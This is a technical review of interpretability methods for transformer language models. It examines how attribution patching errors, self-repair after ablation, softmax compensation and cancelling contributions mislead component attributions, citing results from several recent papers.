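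The score R has the estimate in its denominator, so it rises sharply when effects nearly cancel. In the example, AtP gives 0.1 and the error is 0.9. If the whole error comes from the omitted term, R is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. For a component that has only the indirect effect of −9, the same curvature gives 0.9 / 9.9, or about 0.09. Zhang and Wang's recommended threshold of 0.3 would flag the first component but not the second.

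The same division causes false alarms, because a component that does almost nothing also has an estimate close to zero. In a test on 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M, the threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of those with a relative error above 50%. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged ones had errors that large. For estimates near zero, Zhang and Wang advise looking at the absolute size of the possible error. That makes sense for finding cancelled components, since a possible error of 0.9 matters if the top-ranked components have effects of about 1, but is negligible if they have effects of 50.

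The same curvature term also supplies a correction. In the notation used here,

corrected estimate = AtP(i) − ½ δᵀHδ

(Zhang and Wang measure the effect with the opposite sign, so they add the term.) H is too large to compute in full, but the formula uses only the Hessian-vector product Hδ. One backward pass gives g, and a second differentiates g · δ to give Hδ. On Pythia-410M this took 2.8 times as long as AtP.

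If the patch is large, the remainder matters too, and a single correction can overshoot. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the patch into K equal steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each step. In theory, this reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of K².

They tested the correction on 14 combinations of model and task. They took the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error in their scores as a percentage of the range of true effects. A selection of the results:

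| Model and task | AtP | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling a fact | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |

The one-step correction reduced the error by 4% to 92% in 13 of the 14 combinations. For Pythia-410M on the name task, it more than doubled the error, but using five steps brought the error below AtP's.

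On factual recall, most of the error remained after five steps. Averaging the gradient at ten points along the patch left almost the same error on Gemma-2-2B (40.57%), although this method would be exact with enough points. Either ten points are far too few for this task, or something other than smooth curvature adds to the error.

None of these tests separates cancelled components from the rest. The most relevant case is head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2, which ranked 7th by true effect on the name task but only 27th by AtP. AtP underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well over the threshold, and the correction raised the head to 12th. This pattern is consistent with a successfully repaired cancellation error, but other kinds of curvature could also produce it. Computing the head's direct effect ratio would help distinguish cancellation from these other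 causes.

### What the correction costs

Zhang and Wang propose using the reliability score to decide which components to correct. On GPT-2's name task, they report 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the computation. It is hard to see how this saves computation for the one-step correction, because the score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the estimate, so an analyst must compute the correction to get the score. The score is more useful for deciding which components should get a multi-step correction or an actual patching run.

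There is also a problem with how they obtain corrections for all components at once. The formula calls for a component's own curvature, δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ, with every other component's output left alone. The paper describes computing one product for all components together and then reading off each component's share. That share is

δᵢᵀ (Hᵢ₁δ₁ + Hᵢ₂δ₂ + … + Hᵢₙδₙ)

which adds the component's interactions with all the others to its own curvature. Those interactions could be large for a writing component and the heads that erase its output.

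Computing a separate product for each component would avoid this, but it would need at least two backward passes per component, while activation patching gives the exact answer with one forward pass per component. The correction is therefore worth using only in its shared form. The paper's error bounds for single components don't directly apply to that form, so the measured improvements are better evidence for it than the theory is.

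### Whether earlier fixes are only local

Zhang and Wang argue that earlier repairs, including those of Kramár and colleagues, fail because they account only for the nonlinearity next to the patched component. As evidence, they compare the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the model's output as that neuron changes. The second was 2 to 66 times as large across three model families, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting AtP with the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

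This is good evidence against local curvature corrections. The fix for attention saturation is also local, since it recomputes only the attention weights that a query or key feeds into. GradDrop is not local, because removing layer 3 from the gradient of a component in layer 1 changes how the estimate accounts for the network downstream, and the method compares paths that run all the way to the output.

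GradDrop uses only first derivatives, so it can't show how wrong the estimate of layer 3's response is. It can show that a component's small score depends on a large offsetting path, but it can't recover the true value of 1. The curvature correction can recover that value if the omitted term accounts for most of the error.

Zhang and Wang also compare their method with AtP*, which combines GradDrop and the saturation fix. On the attention heads of Pythia-410M, they report an average error of 4.4% for AtP, 2.9% for AtP* and 1.0% for their correction. However, they had to write their own version of AtP*, and the comparison may not have tested GradDrop. They describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components "whose activation region changes under perturbation", which is not what Kramár and colleagues do. They also list AtP* as requiring the same amount of computation as AtP, although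 GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for every layer. Even a faithful version would do badly on this measure, because GradDrop overstates some scores by design to find components that AtP missed.

### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) proposed learning the errors in attribution patching (AtP) estimates from data. Each activation patching run measures a component's true effect, which also gives the error in its AtP estimate. If other components have similar errors, a few runs can improve the estimates for components that haven't been patched.

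On a single prompt, their method sorts the components by the size of their AtP estimates, divides them into equal groups and patches a few from each. It adds the median error of this sample to every unmeasured estimate, and uses the remaining computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates. The correction works when most errors on the prompt have the same sign. With 256 exact measurements per layer on Gemma-2-9B, the method reduced the average error by 17% to 26% across three tasks, compared with using the same computing time only to patch the components with the largest estimates.

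That improvement probably does little for cancelled components. The median reflects the error of a typical component and is barely affected by the few that are badly wrong. A component with an estimate of 0.1 and an error of 0.9 would receive a small shift and stay near the bottom of the ranking. The runs reserved for the largest estimates would also miss it, so it would be found only if it were in the initial sample.

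The correction is more promising when applied across many prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that a component's error tends to recur across prompts of the same task, so they measure the error on some prompts and use it to correct the component's average effect on others. On factual recall, this reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79%. They project that an analysis may need to cover up to a few thousand prompts before the correction is worth the extra computation.

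The same error can recur across prompts even though, as Kramár and colleagues found, cancellation failures depend on the particular prompt pair. In the two-prompt example, AtP gave 0.1 instead of 1 on one prompt and 2.1 instead of 3 on the other. The error was 0.9 both times, but it made the component look unimportant only on the first prompt, where the direct and indirect effects were more closely balanced. A correction of 0.9 learned on the second prompt would recover the component on the first.

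This depends on someone measuring the component. Zhang and colleagues also use earlier prompts to learn which components to patch on later ones, and for this they measure components with large estimates. A component that is nearly cancelled on most of those prompts would rarely have a large enough estimate to be measured, but choosing some components at random would give it a chance.

### Blocking the indirect paths

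An analyst can also avoid the problem by never adding the opposing paths together. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues do this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which studies a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divide the model's weight matrices into thousands of simple parts, called subcomponents, and use gradients to measure how strongly one influences another. An ordinary gradient would include every route between the two, so they stop the gradient at all other subcomponents, leaving only the direct influence.

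In the five-layer example, this would give separate numbers for the component's direct effect on the output (+10), its effect on the part of layer 3 that cancels it, and that part's effect on the output. A 10% error in layer 3's response would cause a 10% error in one of these numbers instead of a 90% error in the total. The analyst would also see that the component and layer 3 oppose each other, which a total of 1 does not show even when it is accurate.

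The blocked gradient no longer estimates the total effect. For a connection that ends at a token's logit, it measures a direct effect, as direct logit attribution (DLA) does, and can be misread in the same way.

Bushnaq and colleagues check some of their attributions by ablation. After "The princess lost", the model gave "her" a probability of 0.586, and the largest attribution to that word came from a subcomponent in the last layer's attention output. Removing this subcomponent changed the top prediction to "his", which confirms that it mattered. But this is an easy case compared with a subcomponent in the first layer, because only the last layer's MLP comes after it and could have offset its effect.

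Some cancellation can also remain after the blocking. A subcomponent in an MLP layer's first weight matrix influences one in the second through many neurons at once, and the gradient sums their positive and negative contributions. If these nearly cancel, the attribution between the two subcomponents is fragile for the same reason AtP is.

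## How later components compensate when one is removed

Analysts check DLA and AtP scores by rerunning the model with a component ablated or patched. This measures the component's total effect, which is small if later components make up for most of the loss, even when the direct effect is large.

Later components can compensate for the removal of an earlier one in two ways. One may have been erasing the earlier component's output on every ordinary run, and it stops because nothing is left to erase. Another may be a backup that contributes little on ordinary runs and takes over only once the earlier component is gone.

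### Why erasure looks like repair

In the earlier two-head example, head A writes +3.0 and head C writes −2.7 in response. In a second model, head B writes nothing when A is present and +2.7 when A is missing. The rest of the second model contributes −1.5, so both models start with the same logit difference.

| Run | Head A | Later head | Everything else | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
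| Erasure, ordinary run | 3.0 | −2.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Erasure, A removed | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Backup, ordinary run | 3.0 | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Backup, A removed | 0 | 2.7 | −1.5 | 1.2 |

In both models, A has a direct effect of 3.0 and a total effect of 0.3. Self-repair is usually measured as the difference between the two, which is 2.7 here.

With erasure, this gap equals the amount that the eraser removes on an ordinary run. For example, a writing component might add a to the logit difference, and the eraser might add −βa in response. Removing the writer takes away both terms, so the output falls by (1 − β)a, which is βa less than the writer's direct effect of a. Ablating the early head in GELU-4L would probably produce such a gap, because the later heads that erase its output would have less to subtract.

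The two kinds of compensation can be distinguished by the later head's starting contribution, which is −2.7 for the eraser (C) and 0 for the backup (B), but not by the increase in that contribution, which is 2.7 in both models. They can also be distinguished by removing both heads, which lowers the logit difference by 0.3 in the model with the eraser and by 3.0 in the model with the backup.

The distinction between erasure and backup matters for any claim about the ordinary run. With erasure, C cancels most of A's 3.0 before it can affect the prediction. If the model has a backup instead, all of the 3.0 counts towards the prediction, and another component can take over when A is removed.

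### Whole layers in Chinchilla 7B

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found both kinds of compensation in a 32-layer model from the Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they computed the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer on the logit of the model's top prediction. They replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt and recomputed all the direct effects. Single replacements gave noisy results, so they used 15 alternative prompts.

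Comparing the direct effects before and after the ablation shows which later layers reacted. In the paper's examples, removing an attention layer such as layer 18 made the attention heads in layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Many of the later MLP layers had been lowering the logit of the top prediction, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

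To measure the whole reaction, the researchers added up the changes in direct effect across all later layers and compared the sum with the removed layer's direct effect. At middle layers, backup attention and reduced erasure together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer with a direct effect of 3.0 would therefore have a total effect of about 0.9. For every layer after layer 13, restoration was incomplete on average, so ablation scores still carried some information.

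Compensation was most closely related to the change in the network's output at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance. McGrath and colleagues attribute this figure to the Hydra effect, but they also report that almost all of the reaction at layer 23 came from MLP layers erasing less. Backup attention contributed more when they removed earlier layers. Their strongest statistical evidence of compensation therefore mostly reflects a reduction in erasure that was already happening on ordinary runs.

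Earlier researchers had found backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout caused them. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, which encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues ruled out that explanation for their model, which was trained without any dropout. They conjecture that gradient descent sometimes breaks components during training, which would encourage redundancy in the same way, but they did not test this.

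### Single heads, single neurons and the final normalisation

Removing a whole layer is a large disturbance and might trigger compensation that a smaller one would not. A year later, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda removed one attention head at a time. They tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text like its training data, and repeated the test on other models. For many heads in later layers, ablation still harmed the model's predictions less than the head's direct effect suggested. Compensation therefore also occurs outside factual prompts and when only one head is removed.

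The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Removing a head that had favoured the correct token sometimes raised that token's logit. An average such as 70% therefore can't be used to correct an individual ablation score.

Some of the repair did not come from any component but from the final rescaling. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the model scales up whatever remains. If no other component reacts, the change in the correct token's logit is

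Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 12, the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0, and S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling the original logit adds 0.24, the loss of the head subtracts 0.51, and the logit falls by only 0.27. Nearly half of the direct effect has come back without any component changing its output.

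Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. Across several models, they estimate that rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect. They had to clip the share restored on each token to between 0 and 100% to get a usable average, and they treat the result as a sign that the effect exists rather than a precise measurement.

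They also describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is different from a share of the direct effect. If all reactions together restored 70% of a direct effect and rescaling alone restored 30%, rescaling would account for 43% of the repair.

Using a logit difference removes most of this problem. If the two leading tokens have logits of 12 and 10.5, a ratio of 1.02 raises them by 0.24 and 0.21, so the difference grows by only 0.03.

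Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the repair to individual neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where that layer compensated most. On each token, they identified the neuron that contributed most to the repair. Its direct effect was usually negative in the ordinary run and less negative after the ablation, so it behaved like head C. The layer as a whole almost always favoured the correct token, so its total effect did not show that it contained an erasing neuron.

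A few neurons can account for a surprising amount of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the strongest single neuron offset 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the strongest erasing neurons vary from token to token, so an analyst can't list them in advance and allow for them. For the head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also shifted slightly, and their effects largely cancelled out, so the top few neurons' combined repair can exceed the layer's net repair.

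Rushing and Nanda suggest that backups exist because many layers each refine a running guess at the next token. Several heads might then be capable of the same job, and the first to do it would leave a signal in the stream that keeps the others inactive. Two experiments support this idea. When they fed a head in GPT-2 Medium extra copies of its own output, its direct effect shrank. When they gave backup heads in another model the stream that the earlier heads normally read, the backups began to do the earlier heads' job of copying names. But heads with more basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to have backups. Rushing and Nanda call the hypothesis speculative, and the evidence is too mixed to support a stronger claim.

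### How much of a larger removal takes effect

Those two papers removed single layers and heads in models that are now several years old. In 2026, Oskin removed groups of much smaller components, neurons and individual attention channels, from a twelve-layer model he had trained himself. He ranked them by their signed contribution to the predicted token's logit, removed the top 4, 16 or 64 at the position of the prediction, and reran the model. Without compensation, the logit would have fallen by the sum of the contributions he removed.

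| Components removed | Actual fall as a share of the sum |
|---|---|
| 4 | 42% |
| 16 | 50% |
| 64 | 47% |

About half of the expected loss therefore did not appear, whether he removed a handful of components or several dozen. Oskin attributes the shortfall to the remaining components computing something different. This may well be the main cause, but his measurement doesn't separate backup from reduced erasure. Ranking by signed contribution means removing components that favour the token and leaving in place any that erase their outputs. Those components then have less to erase, and the reduced erasure looks like backup.

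The final normalisation probably contributes too. The predicted token's logit was typically 12.3 on this model, so each 1% increase in scale restores about 0.12. The 42–50% figures use this logit and include any such gain, so the share that other components restored could be less than half.

Oskin himself warns against measuring damage this way, because the rescaling changes all the logits together. He recommends the margin, which is the predicted token's logit minus the highest logit among the other tokens. The margin also reaches zero exactly when the prediction changes, so it relates the size of the damage to whether the model's answer changes.

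He explains the advantage by saying that a shift common to all logits cancels in the subtraction. But rescaling multiplies the logits, so its effect doesn't cancel completely. In GPT-2, the typical logit of the predicted token is −77.8. If the strongest rival is at −79.8, a 2% increase in scale moves the two logits to −79.4 and −81.4. The raw logit has fallen by 1.6, which looks like serious damage, but the margin has only grown from 2.00 to 2.04.

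On GPT-2, the raw logit and the margin typically disagreed in 39% of cases about whether a removal had hurt or helped the prediction. The median fall in the raw logit also shrank at four points as Oskin removed more components, which never happened with the margin. On his own model, the two measures typically disagreed in only 3% of cases, so the raw logit is a fair guide there to whether a removal did damage. The 42–50% could still be different if measured by the margin.

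Compensation on this scale makes ablation less informative, but still useful. Removing the 13 components with the largest contributions was enough to change a typical prediction by Oskin's model, while removing 13 at random changed at most 5% of predictions.

### Compensation inside the softmax

The same problem can arise inside a single attention head. The head computes a score for each position in the text and uses the softmax function to convert the scores into weights that add up to 1. If one score falls, the other positions' weights must rise. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) show in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* how this can hide the positions that matter most.

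Let aⱼ be the score for position j, sⱼ its weight, z the model's output and gⱼ = ∂z/∂sⱼ, the rate at which the output would rise if the weight alone increased. Raising one score raises its own weight and lowers all the others:

∂sⱼ/∂aⱼ = sⱼ(1 − sⱼ), and ∂sₖ/∂aⱼ = −sⱼsₖ for every other position k

Adding up the effects on the output gives

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ(1 − sⱼ)gⱼ − Σₖ≠ⱼ sⱼsₖgₖ = sⱼ(gⱼ − Σₖ sₖgₖ)

The last sum runs over all positions, including j, and is the attention-weighted average of the g values. A score therefore has a large gradient only if the g value at its position differs from this average.

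If three positions have weights of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and g values of 10, 10 and 0, the weighted average of g is 9.8. The gradient for either of the first two scores is then 0.49 × (10 − 9.8), or about 0.1, even though those two positions supply everything the head contributes.

Removing either of the first two positions alone also has a small effect, so the small gradient isn't simply an approximation error. Suppose the output is linear in the weights, so the head contributes 9.8. If an analyst removes the first position, the softmax gives most of its weight to the second, and the contribution falls by only 0.2. Removing only the second position has the same effect. Removing both shifts all the weight to the third position, and the contribution falls by 9.8, about 25 times the sum of the two separate effects.

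Kramár and colleagues' fix for saturation wouldn't help here. It would give the true effect of changing a single score, about 0.2, which is still small because each position can compensate for the other.

Edin and colleagues searched for such cases among the most influential 1% of attention weights in several models. They counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and all of those positions had nearly equal g values. Every input contained such cases, with averages of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on thresholds they chose for convenience. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together consistently had more effect than the two separate removals added up, which is more convincing evidence than the counts.

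### Flattening the attention weights

Their remedy recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which makes the weights more equal. It does this only in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, so the model's output stays the same. At their chosen temperature of 2, the example's weights become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. The formula above then gives a gradient of about 0.42 for each of the first two scores, four times the original.

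Flattening the gradient brings the estimate closer to the joint effect and further from the individual one. Lowering both large scores by 4 would reduce the head's contribution by 5.1. The ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 0.8, and the flattened one predicts 3.3. Lowering only one score by 4 would reduce the contribution by 0.19, but the flattened gradient predicts a fall of 1.7, about nine times the actual amount. The method is therefore useful for estimating what the positions do together but misleading for predicting the result of changing a single score.

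The full method, GIM, makes two further changes to the gradients. It holds the normalisation factors constant, which excludes the rescaling effect that Rushing and Nanda described. It also halves gradients where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, because the ordinary gradient counts that input's effect twice. For example, if an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180, but the gradient estimate of the input's effect is 360.

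Edin and colleagues tested GIM on a benchmark in which each method finds the connections responsible for a behaviour and is scored on how faithfully the resulting circuit reproduces it. Over 11 combinations of model and task, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best gradient method that covered all 11 and 0.93 for attribution patching of connections. On the benchmark's second measure, which ignores the signs of the attribution scores, GIM did about as well as the existing method.

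For three of the combinations, the benchmark includes exact patching, which patches each connection separately to measure its true effect. GIM scored lower than exact patching on one (2.24 against 2.30) but much higher on the other two (2.02 against 1.21, and 2.47 against 0.85). Better estimates of individual effects could not explain those two results, because exact patching already measures those effects directly. A circuit test removes many connections at once, so estimates of joint effects may be more relevant to it.

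It is less clear that GIM's advantage comes from flattening the softmax. The authors took out the three changes one at a time on a task that needs less compute, in which the method scores words of the input. One measure was comprehensiveness, which is how far the prediction falls when the highest-scoring words are removed. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and dataset, comprehensiveness fell by about 0.30 without the halving rule and by 0.12 without the constant normalisation. It fell by only 0.01 without the flattened softmax, and the result improved in 9 of the 30 combinations. The authors expect the circuit results to follow the same pattern, in which case most of GIM's advantage comes from the other two changes.

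### Whether to measure the direct or the total effect

Since compensation separates the direct effect from the total effect, researchers disagree about which one an attribution method should aim for.

McGrath and colleagues argue against ranking components by total effect. Ablating a component changes the network, so the results partly reflect behavior that doesn't occur when the network runs normally. A layer that supplies most of the support for a prediction can receive a low score because another layer compensates when it is removed. The researchers add that the network is more likely to compensate for the loss of more important components, which would make total effect least reliable for the components that analysts most want to find.

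Kramár and colleagues' best reply, mentioned earlier, is that direct effects miss every component that contributes only through other components. For example, if the model has to name Barcelona's country, a ranking by direct effect would leave out everything the model computes at the word "Barcelona". They also point out that direct effects are easy to compute for every component, so an analyst who wants them doesn't need AtP.

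This reply shows that the direct effect can't be the only target, but it doesn't defend the total effect in the cases that worry McGrath's team. In those cases, the better measure depends on the kind of compensation. If head C erases A's output on every run, the total effect of 0.3 better describes what A adds to the prediction, and the direct effect of 3.0 is misleading. If B is a backup, the direct effect of 3.0 describes A's contribution on an ordinary run, while the total effect of 0.3 reflects the model's resilience to losing A. McGrath and colleagues warn against relying on direct effects when a later MLP layer will partly undo them.

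An analyst who plans to delete or edit A has a simpler choice, because the total effect of that specific change predicts the result in both cases.

Rushing and Nanda think the dispute often matters less in practice. Someone searching for a circuit only has to decide whether each component belongs in it, and a few components usually have far larger effects than the rest. A very large effect may still be well above the cut-off after losing 70% of its size. This argument is reasonable for the most important components, but compensation varies between components, so it can put borderline ones on the wrong side of the cut-off. The argument is also weak where compensation is nearly complete, as it is for A.

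Edin and colleagues estimate a third target, the joint effect, which works well for backups because removing A and B together reveals the full 3.0. They say the right choice of target depends on whether the change under study would affect all the interacting parts at once. This is hard to determine for a change early in the network, because the number of paths to later layers grows exponentially with depth. GIM assumes that the change would affect all the interacting parts.

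None of these measures determines which component to credit when a backup exists. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the layer that acted or the ones that would have replaced it. They suggest drawing on the theory of actual causality, an attempt to define what caused a particular outcome even when something else would have produced it anyway.

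## How totals and averages hide opposing contributions

Whichever effect an analyst measures, they usually add the scores over components, average them over prompts, or rank training examples by them before drawing a conclusion. The scores include both positive and negative numbers, so even if every score is correct, the result can depend heavily on how that step treats the signs.

### Three ways to count the components behind a prediction

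Suppose an analyst has scored every component and wants to know how few of them account for 90% of a prediction. That requires a total to take 90% of, and Oskin compares three. Let κᵤ be component u's direct contribution to the predicted token's logit, and let N be the sum of all the contributions. With the components ranked from the largest contribution to the smallest, the count is the smallest n that satisfies one of these conditions:

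Net: κ₍₁₎ + … + κ₍ₙ₎ ≥ 0.9 · N

Positive: κ₍₁₎ + … + κ₍ₙ₎ ≥ 0.9 · Σ max(κᵤ, 0)

Absolute: |κ|₍₁₎ + … + |κ|₍ₙ₎ ≥ 0.9 · Σ |κᵤ|

The absolute count has to rank contributions by absolute value and add those values. If negative contributions make up half of the absolute total, the positive ones alone can't reach 90% of it.

In the earlier two-head example, head A contributed 3.0, head C −2.7 and everything else 1.2. If "everything else" is a single component, the three counts are all different.

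| Total | Value | 90% of it | Components needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net | 1.5 | 1.35 | 1 (A) |
| Positive | 4.2 | 3.78 | 2 (A and everything else) |
| Absolute | 6.9 | 6.21 | 3 |

Oskin's main model has 46,080 components, counting each neuron and each attention channel. Across 115 predictions that the model gave a probability of at least 0.3, the median counts were 53 (net), 11,974 (positive) and 23,971 (absolute). The same attribution on the same predictions involves from about a thousandth to about half of the model, depending on the count used.

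The counts differ so much because the contributions against the predicted token were typically 20 times the net. For every 1.0 of net contribution, the model writes about 21 in favour of the token and 20 against it, a cancellation ratio of about 41. Opposition of 20 times the net is well above the median of seven for all eighteen models. (The abstract compares the opposing contributions with "the mass carrying" the token, but if that meant all the positive contributions, the net would be negative.)

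The gap also appears in twelve models that other people trained. Their net counts ranged from 31 for OPT 125M to 330 for Mistral 7B, and each absolute count was between 106 and 1,102 times the model's net count.

### What the net count leaves out

The top 53 components add up to 90% of the net contribution, but if the positive contributions total 21 times the net, those components supply only about 4% of the support for the prediction. Adding the remaining positive contributions would raise the running sum past 100% of the net to about 2,100%, before the negative contributions brought it back down.

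The net count can also fall because opposition has increased. If head C stopped writing its −2.7, the net would rise from 1.5 to 4.2 and the count from one component to two, even though all other contributions stayed the same. A small count can therefore mean that support is concentrated in a few components or that most of it is cancelled. Cancellation doesn't explain every small count, since OPT 125M had the lowest net count of the twelve outside models and by far the least cancellation.

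The net total doesn't correct the individual credits either. A's credit is 3.0, or 200% of the net, even though removing A lowers the output by only 0.3.

Oskin sets the opposing contributions aside because he thinks they have little to do with the particular token. To test this, he collected, for each model, a hundred pairs of positions that shared their last four tokens but led to different confident predictions. If dedicated components had suppressed the losing token, removing them should have made it win. Removing the eight strongest opponents of the losing token did this in only 8% to 26% of pairs, and he reports that it would have done the same for any token. Removing the eight strongest supporters of the winning token changed the prediction in 30% to 72% of pairs.

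This result is good evidence that no small group of components blocks a particular token. It is weaker evidence that the opposition as a whole doesn't matter, because the opposition is spread over thousands of components and only eight were removed.

### Does the net ranking find the right components?

Oskin also tested whether removing the highest-ranked components affects the predicted token more than other tokens. He defined specificity as the fall in the predicted token's logit divided by the average absolute change in the other logits.

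| Ranking | 4 removed | 16 removed | 64 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By signed contribution | 3.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| By absolute contribution | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| By activation size | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The signed ranking was the most specific at every size. The absolute ranking did badly because it includes components that strongly oppose the token, and removing those can raise the token's logit. The test partly favors the signed ranking, because it gives a better score when the token's logit falls, and the signed ranking selects components that raise that logit.

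The test compares rankings, so it can't show which total to use. The net and positive counts use the same ranking and differ only in where they stop. Specificity is therefore a reason to keep the signs when choosing components to remove, but not a reason to prefer 53 to 11,974.

A more direct check is to test the selected components alone. Oskin kept the components that his accounting had identified at the position of the prediction and replaced all the others there. The prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases when he replaced the others with zeros, but in only 5% when he used their average outputs and 3% when he used their outputs on other text. He points out that zeros inflate the result because they also remove the opposing contributions. Removing only the identified components changed the prediction in 74% to 81% of cases. The net accounting is therefore much better at finding components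 that a prediction depends on than at finding a set that can produce it.

A small set of components can be enough to produce the known answer, but ranking components by contribution doesn't reliably identify such a set. Oskin searched for these sets by adding and removing components while checking whether the model still gave the known answer. When the search succeeded, the median set had eight components, with everything else at the same position set to zero. The eight components with the largest contributions reproduced the answer for only 7% of predictions.

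### When credit passes through many small totals

Oskin's count uses the net total once, to set the stopping point. Dividing every contribution by the same positive total can't change their order, but the order can change if a method divides by a different total at each component it passes through.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, describe such a method. It starts with each component's direct contribution to a logit and passes that credit back, step by step, until it reaches the input words. In its simplest form, a component that has received credit I would divide it among its n inputs in proportion to their signed contributions c₁ to cₙ:

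Iᵢ = I · cᵢ / (c₁ + … + cₙ)

Suppose a component has a credit of 1 and two inputs that contribute 3.0 and −2.7. Their sum is 0.3, so the inputs get credits of +10 and −9. The credits still add up to 1, but if this happens at three successive steps, the largest credit is 1,000. An input can then rank first, far above an input with a larger effect, because its route passed through several nearly cancelled sums.

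Oskin's diagrams show a mild case, in which one component supplies 218% of another's net input. He also finds that cancellation is much more severe among the inputs to a component (a factor of roughly a thousand) than at the model's output (about twenty). Very small totals would therefore be common in a method that works backwards. His dependency graph avoids the compounding because it uses the totals only to choose which components to include at each step, and doesn't multiply the shares together.

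Oskin reports that Chen and colleagues found that a purely signed denominator made their ranking no better than chance. A later version of their paper, with a different subtitle, describes the results as stable across choices of normalisation, so it is unclear how general the failure is. They still set a minimum value for the denominator, because near-cancellation would otherwise amplify the credit without limit.

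Oskin describes the floor as a fraction of the absolute total and sets its parameter to 0.8. If that parameter is the fraction, the denominator in the example rises from 0.3 to 0.8 × 5.7 = 4.56, and the credits become 0.66 and −0.59. These are a sensible size, but they add up to 0.07 instead of 1. This floor would apply whenever the cancellation ratio exceeded 1.25, so at the levels of cancellation Oskin reports, the method would almost always divide by 80% of the absolute total.

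*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes that its normalised scores are undefined when the denominator is zero, and that putting a floor on the denominator makes them different statistics. An analyst who uses a floor should therefore report it and check whether changing it changes the ranking.

### Averaging over prompts

Positive and negative effects can also cancel when an analyst averages a component's effect over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true importance as the absolute value of its average patching effect, |mean of I|, where I is the effect on one prompt pair. Their attribution patching (AtP) estimate instead averages the absolute values, mean of |Î|, where Î is the estimate of I. They do this so that positive and negative estimates are less likely to cancel and hide an important component.

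Janiak and colleagues advise averaging direct logit attribution (DLA) scores over varied prompts so that misleading scores cancel. This seems to conflict with the concern that averages hide opposing contributions.

An example with four prompts shows when each is right. The correct word is "bottom" on prompts 1 and 2 and "top" on prompts 3 and 4. A head's score on a prompt measures how much it favours the correct word over the wrong one. Head P always favours "bottom". Head Q favours the correct word. Head R favours whichever of the two words appeared last in the text, which happens to be correct on prompts 1 and 3.

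| Head | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Q | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| R | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The signed average is suitable for identifying heads that help the model answer correctly across the task, because only Q does. But it can miss heads that use the text to influence individual predictions, such as R, which gets a score of zero. The absolute average gives R a high score, but it scores P just as highly even though P does not use the text.

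Neither average distinguishes P from R, but centring the scores does. The analyst first measures all four prompts in the same direction, "bottom" minus "top", which gives P scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and R scores of 2, −2, −2, 2. The analyst then subtracts each head's average from its scores. P's scores all become zero, while R's stay the same because their average is already zero. The average absolute values are now 0 for P, 1 for Q and 2 for R.

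AtP already does something similar, so the two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. P's output is the same on both prompts of a pair, so the difference AtP uses is zero, and AtP gives P a score of zero however the analyst averages. DLA doesn't subtract anything, so a constant output can get a large score on every prompt. Taking absolute values before averaging is therefore much safer with AtP than with DLA.

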